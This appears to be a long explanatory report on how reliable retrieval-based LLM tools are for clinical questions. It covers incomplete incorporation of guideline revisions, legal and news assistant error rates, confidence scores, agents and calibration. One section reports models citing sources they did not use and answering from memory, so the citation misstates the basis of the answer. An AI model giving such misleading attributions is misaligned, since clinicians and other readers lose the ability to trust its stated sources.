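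Suppose a guideline used to halve a dose when kidney function fell below 60. It now does so below 45, except in patients over 80, for whom the limit is still 60. An answer that gives 45 but omits the exception recognises the revision without fully incorporating it, and an 85-year-old with a kidney function of 50 would receive twice the right dose. (The guideline is invented.)

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the revisions and fully incorporated 77.9%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The open models had gaps of 26 to 37 points. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but none had a significantly smaller gap.

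The gap between recognition and full incorporation is less alarming than it sounds, because recognition is a lenient standard and full incorporation is a strict one. An answer can leave out a detail of the revision and still be right. Clinical correctness is a more useful measure for a hospital, and Sol was wrong on 8.4% of the revisions even with the evidence in its input. Omissions are still a serious concern. Two clinicians assessed 300 answers from the study and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision, and 61 of those were clinically incorrect.

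Retaining the old recommendation explains only a small part of this problem. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content. Common errors included missing conditions, the wrong patient group and the wrong strength of recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full incorporation barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

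Qwen3-4B also did worse when the new recommendation was longer. This is a good reason to show clinicians the guideline passage next to the answer, so they can see conditions the model left out.

The exact percentages depend partly on GPT-5, which selected the revisions and judged most of the answers. In a set of 300 answers, GPT-5 found full incorporation in 57% and the clinicians found it in 52%. The test also gave the models the old recommendation, which would not happen if the hospital removed old versions from its store, so the results may overstate how often the hospital's tool would mix old and new advice. But the test also supplied the right guideline, so it leaves out any errors that occur before the model receives it.

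*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing such conflicts. It trains small extra components to estimate whether a passage is relevant, whether it is factually consistent and whether the model could answer without it, and to pass these estimates to the model. In tests mainly on small open models, the method reduced the rate at which misleading text overrode a correct answer by 29.3 points compared with ordinary prompting. A hospital that rents its model usually cannot use this method, because it requires adding trained inputs to the model.

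### Citations that played no part in the answer

A model can cite a real, relevant page without using it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages supplied to it, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, it had answered from memory.

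Across six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, the share of cases answered from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. A familiar event placed in the wrong century is a good reason to doubt a passage, so the smaller changes give a fairer estimate. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both dates and said that the source looked wrong, which is arguably the best available response.

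In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for other answers. Readers therefore can't tell from a citation whether the model relied on the source.

Abbas and colleagues also tried software that judges whether a passage supports a statement, and it did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This may well happen in ordinary use, but it does not explain the result here, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory matched a number in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the cited answers based on the passages did. A person, or a simple program comparing the numbers,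 would have caught the mismatch that the software missed.

Walters and colleagues' results also suggest that opening the cited page can reveal outdated answers. When they asked open questions and requested sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. Opening the page would not have exposed the PayPal error, because the cited article was as outdated as the answer.

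### Legal research tools and news assistants

Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. According to Magesh and colleagues, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said in early 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with more than 200 legal questions, preregistered their plan and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

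The three tools hallucinated on 17–33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI had the lowest rate (17%) and answered 65% accurately, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest (33%) and answered 42% accurately. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so retrieval helped, but much less than advertised.

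Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated on at least 17% of the questions. It refused or gave an incomplete answer to more than 60% of them, so more than two in five of its complete answers must have been false.

Some of the errors match the steps described above. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law test that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, so it either failed to find the current law or found it and didn't use it. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

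These figures describe products from 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the tools appear to be older versions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cited the 17–33% range in June as evidence that such tools hallucinate. The range is good evidence that a professional database does not guarantee correct answers, but buyers have to test current tools directly because it is poor evidence of those tools' error rates.

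AI assistants had comparable problems with news in 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists judge how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The test, described in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20% (EBU press release, 2025).

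The 45% includes true statements with missing or misleading attribution, so it is not the share of false answers. Gemini's rate of 76% came largely from poor sourcing. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. It also reports that significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study in February 2025 to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only comparable questions, since the overall figure was 45%. The assistants have changed since then, and the broadcasters have an interest in how their work is credited. For a team choosing a tool, the distinction between bad sourcing and false content is more useful than the overall rate.

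### Web search, document store or live feed

The hospital can obtain current information in three ways, and different questions call for different ones.

| Source | Suitable questions | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Open web search | New events that the hospital's documents don't cover | Outdated copies, rules for other countries or patients, unreliable pages |
| Curated document store | Doses, interactions, guidelines | Missing documents and old versions that nobody has replaced |
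| Live data feed | Test results, stock, recalled batches | Wrong patient, wrong unit or an old reading |

Most drug questions should go to the document store, because pharmacists can choose its contents, remove old versions and label the rest. Its accuracy also depends on how often they update it. If 2% of the answers about cancer treatment change each month (the invented rate used earlier) and pharmacists update the store monthly, each change waits half a month on average, so an average of only about 1% of the answers are out of date.

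Even professionally managed stores can take in false material. In June 2023, a US judge sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases and attached one of the cases to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis loaded the full text of that invented case, with links to other invented cases, and took several days to remove it. The hospital should have a pharmacist approve each document before it enters the store, even if software collects it.

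This morning's potassium result should come from a live feed. Hu and colleagues excluded data that changes by the minute or second from their test because they think it needs specialised tools instead of web search. The hospital's software should request the result using the patient's identifier and display it with its unit and time. The model does not need to retype the number, and doing so could introduce an error.

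The software can search the web when the store has nothing on a question, for example on the day a regulator issues a warning. It can restrict the search to regulators' and manufacturers' sites and tell the clinician that the answer came from outside the store.

### Checking a cited answer

The team can test the tool on a sample of answers by checking whether each cited source exists, is current and supports the answer, and whether the answer changes when someone removes or alters the source.

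A program that checks whether a source exists should compare the title as well as the reference number. UNC Law Library reports that both legal databases have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation. To check that the source is current, the program should compare the source's version with the publisher's latest, because the date on the page may only show when someone republished it.

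A program can first check whether each number in the reply appears in the cited passage. A pharmacist then reads the passage to see whether it supports the reply and applies to the patient in the question. The pharmacist should also look for conditions that the reply omits, since ChronoEvo suggests that omissions are common even when the model has the right guideline.

To answer the last question, the team needs a copy of the document store that clinicians cannot reach. If the team removes the only document that contains the answer, the tool should abstain or refer the question. If the tool gives the same answer with another citation, the result is harder to interpret, because another document may contain the same fact. Abbas and colleagues found that a score based on removing one passage at a time ranked an answer from memory above other answers only 54–67% of the time, where 50% is chance.

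Altering the source is more informative. The team might change "every 12 hours" to "every 8 hours" throughout the test copy, including titles and summaries, and ask the question again. When Abbas and colleagues overlooked the titles, their measured rates roughly doubled. The new value should be plausible, since a model is right to reject a hundredfold overdose. An answer of "every 8 hours" means that the tool used the document, while "every 12 hours" suggests that it relied on memory and might also ignore the next real revision. The team should count answers that give both figures and question the source separately.

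If the tool repeats the original value for 10 of 200 altered questions (invented figures), the rate is 5%, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. Measuring this rate in advance is better than flagging individual answers in use, because when Abbas and colleagues tried to detect answers from memory automatically, more than half of the flags were wrong at every setting. The sample should include plenty of familiar drugs, especially ones with recently revised doses. Even when given passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 13% of the facts it could recall without them, compared with 3% of the facts it could not.

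## Obtaining a confidence score for an answer

The hospital's pharmacists have time to check 200 of the 1,000 questions they receive each week. Better documents will reduce wrong answers, but the team still needs a confidence score to choose which 200 to check, so that they catch as many of the remaining errors as possible. The methods for computing a score differ in how much computation they need, what access to the model they require and, most importantly, which errors they miss.

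### What a good ranking is worth

Researchers usually report a score's discrimination as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. They form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A useless score has an AUROC of 50%, and a figure well below 50% means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

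Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. Sending the 200 lowest-scoring answers to the pharmacists would catch about 26 of the 50 errors at an AUROC of 75% and about 40 at 90%. A random 200 would include only ten errors on average.

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that some papers count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, while others accept any answer with the same meaning. An AUROC can be higher under one rule than the other, so comparisons within a single study are safest.

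The methods a team can use often depend on its access to the model. A hospital that rents a model always receives the text of the answer and may receive token probabilities, but it usually can't see the model's internal activity.

| Method | Access needed | Extra calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Probability of one token | One |
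| Verbalized confidence | Text | None or one |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text | About ten, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Text, sometimes with probabilities | About ten, plus comparisons |
| Classifier on internal activity | Internal activity and labelled examples | None after training |
| Second model as judge | Text | One, to the other model |

### Token probabilities

The scores that need the least extra computation use numbers the model already computes when it generates an answer. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. For example, if an answer about a maximum dose has four tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.70, 0.99 and 0.95 (invented numbers), its sequence probability is about 0.65.

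Longer answers get lower products because they have more tokens, so many scores use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity. The mean for these four tokens is a reassuring 0.90, but the token for the dose had a probability of only 0.70. If the developer supplies token probabilities, the hospital's software could use the lowest probability among the tokens that make up the number. Another score, mean token entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens at each position, so it requires more than the chosen token's probability.

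These scores measure uncertainty about the next token, which may only be uncertainty about wording. A model might give "4 g daily" and "4 grams a day" a probability of 0.5 each, so either answer scores only 0.5 even though the dose is always the same. The score can also be too high when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning includes a dose, the model may repeat it in the final answer with a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong.

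### Asking the model about its answer

In the P(True) method, the software gives the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token for "true". If the developer doesn't supply token probabilities, the software can ask ten times and count how often the reply is "true", which requires ten extra calls.

To get verbalized confidence, the software prompts the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. The model can give this number along with its answer, which needs no extra call. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage version in *Why Don't You Know?*. They gave the question and the finished answer back to the model and asked only for the probability that the answer was correct. This takes one extra call but lets researchers test every method on the same answers.

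Both methods can detect a mistake that the model would recognise on a second look, such as a slip in arithmetic. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which large models could assess their own claims, though training on human preferences could make these assessments less reliable. *The Origins of Stochasticity* argues against self-assessment because it combines two uncertainties, one from answering and one from judging the answer. A more serious problem for the hospital is that the model relies on the same training data for both steps, so a model that learned an old maximum dose may well confirm it when asked.

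### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

A model that has no basis for an answer will often give different answers when asked again. To measure this, the software asks the model the same question about ten times, at a temperature high enough to allow variation. At a temperature near zero, the replies would be almost identical and every answer would look certain.

Suppose the tool is asked ten times for the maximum daily dose of a drug. Six replies give 4 g, three give 3 g and one gives 2 g, in various wordings (invented numbers). The simplest score is the share that gives the most common dose, 60%. A score called Deg averages the similarity between all pairs of replies and subtracts it from 1. If replies with the same dose have a similarity of 1 and others 0, then

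Deg = 1 − (6² + 3² + 1²)/10² = 0.54

One measure of a model's uncertainty is the chance that two of its replies to the same question, picked at random and possibly the same one twice, disagree. In practice, a language model trained to compare sentences can rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, first groups the replies by meaning and then measures how widely they are spread over the groups. If pₖ is the share of replies in group k,

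semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

For the ten replies, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten replies with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten replies gave 4 g in different words, the semantic entropy would be 0, but an entropy calculated over exact wordings would still be 2.30 nats.

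This version counts replies, so it needs only their text. Another version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the replies in it, so it also needs token probabilities.

Semantic entropy depends on grouping replies correctly by meaning. The usual test puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other. "At most 4 g a day" and "no more than 4 g in 24 hours" belong together, but "at most 4 g a day in adults" forms a separate group because it doesn't imply the same limit for children. *The Origins of Stochasticity* made these comparisons with a small language model trained on pairs of sentences. For doses, a program that extracts the number and converts the unit is probably safer, because a language model might treat "4 g" and "4 mg" as equivalent.

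Ten replies also give only a rough estimate of how much the model's answers vary. If the model gives a different dose 5% of the time, that dose will be missing from about 60% of all sets of ten. Even with only ten replies per question, a hospital asking 1,000 questions a week would be paying for 10,000 extra replies a week.

### Errors that a model repeats

If all ten replies give 4 g, there is one group with a share of 1, and semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The result is the same whether 4 g is still the maximum or a regulator lowered it to 3 g last month. Asking 100 times would not help, because entropy measures how much the replies vary, not whether they are correct.

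Agreement therefore works better against invented answers than against outdated ones, which had lower entropy on average in Elbadry and colleagues' tests.

If the document store still contains last year's guideline, a tool that uses retrieval may repeat the old dose ten times out of ten.

Liang and colleagues give an example from mathematics in which a model with half a billion parameters repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, so its semantic entropy was low. However, its internal activity was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. One example from such a small model is weak evidence, but it suggests a reason to use internal activity when it is available.

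### Trained classifiers and second models

To train a classifier on internal activity, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record its hidden state, a long list of numbers h, at some point in the network. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. After training, the calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

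Liang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for this approach. A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden state, and the meanings of its replies depend on those probabilities. Information can be lost at each stage, so the hidden state should contain at least as much as the replies. But a classifier has to find that information, and it learns only from its training examples. Naboulsi's detector for general statements, for example, did not work on citations. A hospital with its own open model would need labelled drug questions to train the classifier, including some about recent changes.

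A second model can act as a judge by reading the question and the answer and returning a verdict or a probability. It may catch an error that the first model repeats every time if it has newer training data or the current guideline. But two models trained on much the same web pages may share the error. Lin and colleagues similarly note that groups of agents may agree because of similar training rather than independent evidence.

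The judge's accuracy is easy to overestimate. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark answers, and it agreed with a human marker on 98% of answers to questions with one right answer. However, GPT-5 was given the reference answers. The hospital has no reference answer to a new question from the ward, so this result is weak evidence of how well a judge would do there. The hospital could more realistically give the judge the relevant guideline, and pharmacists should test the judge on answers with known errors.

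### How the methods compare

*The Origins of Stochasticity* tested 16 scores on four small open models and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning. The table gives AUROCs for the small models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 67.6% | 84.7% | 61.8% | 59.7% |
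| P(True) | 65.0% | 85.8% | 52.3% | 48.7% |
| Verbalized probability | 57.7% | 73.1% | 60.4% | 51.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 69.9% | 75.3% | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| Deg | 69.9% | 75.7% | 81.4% | 83.6% |

P(True) was the best of the 16 scores for Qwen3-4B but no better than chance for Llama-3.2-3B. Deg and a closely related score ranked first overall across tasks and measures, but both were about ten points behind P(True) on Qwen3-4B, so the paper's claim that they "consistently outperform" the others is too strong. For the hospital, this means that a score's results on one model do not predict its results on another.

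The task matters as much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 51% for Qwen3-4B and Deg had 52%. On HumanEval, a programming test, semantic entropy had 47%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its figures are less certain.

Some of the comparisons are also indirect, because the scores were probably computed on different answers. On GSM8K, sequence probability and verbalized probability had similar AUROCs for Qwen3-4B, 61% and 59%. But as the least certain answers were removed, the error rate among the remaining answers averaged 94% for sequence probability and 69% for verbalized probability. Two scores that rank answers about equally well should not differ this much on the same answers, so the model probably gave different, and better, answers when the prompt also asked for a probability.

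One agreement score, eccentricity, had AUROCs of 26–37% on TriviaQA for all four small models. Reversing the ranking would turn 26% into 74%. Goloburda and colleagues found that eccentricity worked about as well as other agreement scores, so a reversed sign in the code seems more likely than a failure of the method. Before using any score, a hospital should test it on a few answers already known to be right or wrong, to check which of them get higher values.

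These models have at most four billion parameters, and a hospital would probably rent a much larger one. Asking a model for its confidence may work better with larger models. In Goloburda and colleagues' tests on questions with one right answer, this method, called verbalized confidence, had a prediction–rejection ratio of 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. A ratio of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. But GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 questions wrong, so its score depends on how the method ranked those 28 answers.

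### Questions with several answers or a missing detail

A confidence score can be low because the model lacks the answer or because of the question itself. To separate these causes, Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 confidence scores on five models.

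The table gives prediction–rejection ratios averaged over the models. The third column of figures combines the single-answer and ambiguous questions, and the last combines all three kinds of question.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | With ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
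| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density measures how much probability the model assigns to replies close in meaning to its main answer. It was the best score when each question had one right answer, but it lost much of its advantage on other questions. All 16 scores performed worse on average when the questions were of different kinds.

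A model looks less certain than it should when a question has several acceptable answers. Suppose a clinician asks for one antibiotic suitable for a common infection, and four drugs are equally good. A well-informed model may give each a probability of 25%. Its repeated replies will then differ in meaning, so semantic entropy will be high even though every reply is right. If high-entropy answers are sent to pharmacists for review, the pharmacists would receive questions that didn't need them.

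Ambiguous questions cause the more dangerous error. If a clinician asks for the dose of methotrexate without naming the disease, the model may give the arthritis dose in all ten replies. Semantic entropy is then 0, but the dose is wrong for a patient with cancer. Goloburda and colleagues found that models often answered ambiguous questions confidently, and that the scores showed less uncertainty for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions. They also cite work by Tomov and colleagues in which the scores performed close to chance when the uncertainty came from the question or the data rather than from missing knowledge.

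The averages hide large differences between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored slightly higher on questions with several right answers (0.640) than on single-answer questions (0.611), and for Qwen-2.5-14B it scored about the same on both. For the two most accurate models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, the published averages imply that its score fell from about 0.60 on single-answer questions to about 0.25 on questions with several right answers. These two figures are uncertain because the models made few errors, but they give no reason to expect that a stronger model will prevent this drop.

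The models almost never asked for the missing detail, and GPT-4.1 never did in 539 ambiguous questions. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to answer in one sentence and to "provide only the answer". A hospital can instead instruct the model to ask for missing information, and its software can require the disease, the patient's age and the kidney function before it requests a dose. This check should come before the confidence score, because the score may look reassuring when the model has filled the gap with an assumption.

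### Splitting a long answer into claims

A reply to a clinician may contain a dose, an adjustment for kidney function, two interactions and several warnings. If it makes 12 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or 54%. A single score for the reply doesn't show which claim to check.

Semantic entropy also works poorly on long replies. Ten long replies will nearly always differ in some detail, so each forms its own group and the entropy is close to 2.30 nats for almost every question. The software therefore has to score each claim separately. A language model first splits the reply into statements that make sense alone, so "Halve it below 30" becomes "halve the dose of this drug when kidney function is below 30 mL a minute". For each claim, the model then writes a question that the claim answers, such as "At what level of kidney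 function should the dose be halved?" The software asks that question several times and compares the answers with the claim.

With 12 claims and five replies to each question, this takes one call to split the reply, 12 to write the questions and 60 to answer them, or 73 in all, before any comparisons of meaning. Generating the whole reply ten more times and checking each claim against the new versions takes less compute. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods that *The Origins of Stochasticity* tested, works similarly. A claim gets a high score if most versions support it and a low score if they contradict it. A claim that they leave out is harder to interpret, because a model may omit a true but minor detail.

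Averaging the scores of individual claims can hide a low one. If 11 claims score 0.99 and the dose scores 0.40, the average is still 0.94. The hospital should score the dose separately and display a low score next to the claim it concerns.

Splitting a reply into separate claims can introduce errors. If the reply is "halve the dose, except in patients over 80" and the software keeps only the first part, it may give a high score to a claim that is wrong for an 85-year-old. Omissions in the reply itself are worse, because the software can't score a claim that isn't there. A reply about a missed dose of Biktarvy that leaves out the 18-hour limit could receive a high score for every claim it contains. For common question types, the hospital can give the software a list of the conditions that a complete answer must include.

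### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of actions, such as searches and calculations, and uses the result of each in later steps. The hospital might build one that reads a patient's record, requests the latest kidney result, finds the guideline and calculates a dose. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the probability that all 50 succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 95% per step, it is about 8%.

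Steps are rarely independent, and Lin and colleagues show how misleading it can be to multiply their confidence scores. Suppose a single coin toss decides the outcome of both steps in a task. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 25%. But the true chance of completing the task is 50% if heads makes both steps succeed, and zero if the first step needs heads and the second needs tails.

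The correct calculation multiplies each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. In tests on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that a step was more likely to succeed when the steps before it had, so multiplying the average success rates underestimated the chance of a run without errors. The 61% may also be too low for a real agent because many agents can repeat a failed search or correct a mistake.

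Asking the agent how likely it was to succeed worked poorly in the main experiment. An agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. At each of up to six steps, it could look up an article or finish with an answer, and it stated its confidence in that step and the probability that its final answer would be right. It succeeded on 66% of the questions.

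The stated probability of success had an AUROC of 59.1%, compared with 56.2% for a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far and 63.0% for the product of the stated confidences for the individual steps. With only 300 questions, these differences are too small to establish which score is best, but none of the three scores would help much in choosing which runs to check. The stated probability was too low on average at the start of a run and too high near the end. In further tests with other models, including runs of up to 50 steps on ALFWorld, stated confidence again did not consistently do better than the step count.

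The length of a run can make a score look better than it is. In the HotpotQA test, the agent succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and in 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A formula that also used the final number of steps had an AUROC of 64.5%, higher than any of the other scores. That formula can't score a run in progress, because the final number of steps isn't known yet. A vendor's score should therefore have to predict success better than the number of steps taken so far.

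Repeated sampling is harder to apply to agents than to single answers. Ten runs of a 50-step agent take 500 steps, and some actions are unsafe to repeat. Actions are also hard to group by meaning, because differently worded searches may return the same guideline and nearly identical requests may open different patients' records.

Some errors come from outside the model. If the laboratory system returns last week's kidney result, the agent may calculate the dose correctly from it, state high confidence and give the same answer ten times. No score based on the model's replies can show that the result is old, so the hospital's software has to check the result's date.

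## Testing and correcting the confidence score

Suppose the hospital's model states a probability with every answer, and the pharmacists mark its answers to 500 deliberately hard questions. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only three levels of confidence. (All figures for these 500 answers are invented.)

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
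| 95% | 300 | 246 | 82% | 13 points |
| 75% | 120 | 78 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 80 | 40 | 50% | 5 points |

A clinician who believed the 95% would expect 15 wrong answers among the 300. There were 54.

### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram plots this table, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. The points for a perfectly calibrated score lie on the diagonal. All three of the hospital's points lie below it, so the model is overconfident at every level.

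Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and the share right, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.13 + 0.24 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.11

Real scores take many values, so the software first sorts the answers into bins, often ten of equal width. The choice of bins affects the result because errors within a bin can cancel. If half the answers in the 80–90% bin have a stated confidence of 81% and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 89% and are right 81% of the time, the bin's gap is zero. Chance, however, raises the ECE, because the accuracy in a small bin rarely matches the stated confidence exactly. A perfectly calibrated score with the hospital's three levels would still have an ECE of about 0.02 on average when measured on 500 answers.

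The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² and a wrong one adds 0.95², so

Brier score = (246 × 0.05² + 54 × 0.95² + 78 × 0.25² + 42 × 0.75² + 40 × 0.45² + 40 × 0.55²) / 500 = 0.196

The 54 wrong answers at 95% account for half of the total. When answers fall into a few levels, as here, the score also splits into two parts:

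0.196 = 0.013 + 0.183

The first part is the average squared gap in the table, and a correction can remove it. The second part is the average of (share right) × (share wrong) across the three levels. It remains after any correction that keeps those levels, because each level contains both right and wrong answers.

### Good calibration with poor ranking, and the reverse

The model was right on 364 of the 500 questions, or 72.8%. If it had stated 72.8% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero and its AUROC 50%, no better than ranking the answers at random. Its Brier score would have been 0.198, almost the same as its actual score of 0.196, so the three confidence levels carried little usable information at face value. Dividing every stated figure by ten, to 9.5%, 7.5% and 5.5%, would raise the ECE to 0.64 but leave the AUROC at 65%, because the order of the answers would not change.

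One real model, Gemma3-12B, shows both patterns. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked it and ten other open models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. On school science questions, Gemma3-12B had an ECE of only 0.068 and an AUROC of 51%. It was right 89% of the time and usually stated a confidence close to 89%, whether or not the particular answer was right. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, its ECE was much worse at 0.262, but its AUROC was better at 64%. A vendor who quotes only a low ECE may therefore be selling a score that can't pick out the answers pharmacists need to check.

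### How overconfident models are

In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, words from specific places in well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who picks one of the four options at random and states 25% confidence each time has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

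Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. A difference of 0.002 from a single volunteer means nothing by itself. Being right more often also improves a Brier score, and Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions compared with the volunteer's 70.5%. If each had given their own average accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's actual score was better than that by 0.103, and Gemini's by only 0.040. The volunteer therefore seems to have been better at judging which answers were right, while Gemini scored about as well because more of its answers were right.

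*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026), a preregistered study, covers more questions but older models. It tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

One of the sets, LifeEval, asks a model to guess the age at which a person will die, given their sex and an age they have already reached. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability, so the researchers could check each stated figure directly. For five reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability. For six other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, it was 0.48. (These correlations appear to come from LifeEval alone, the only set with a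 known probability for each answer.)

Reasoning training may explain the difference, but most of the other models were smaller or older, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Guessing a lifespan is also an unusually favourable task because, unlike a question about a drug interaction, the question itself shows how hard it is. A guess within 20 years is clearly more likely to be right than a guess within one year.

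*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) covers the newest models. Six models answered 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, three times each, and stated their confidence in each answer. When the folder held only the documents they needed, GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 of its answers in the 90–100% confidence range. Its average stated confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 put 97 answers in that range, with an average stated confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right.

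Fable 5 was much less well calibrated below that range. It gave 20 answers with a stated confidence in the 80s, averaging 86%, and 65% of them were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the model's accuracy in the top range fell to 88.9% while its stated confidence barely changed.

The counts for the full folder also show that a single overconfidence figure conveys little. Qwen3.8-Max was less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 74% compared with 79%, but it was right on 93% of its answers in the top range and on none of the ten it rated below 60%. Treating each range as one score gives an AUROC of about 85% for Qwen and 57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because it ignores any ranking within the top range, but Qwen's score is still the better starting point for a team that can correct it afterwards.

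### Why the results differ

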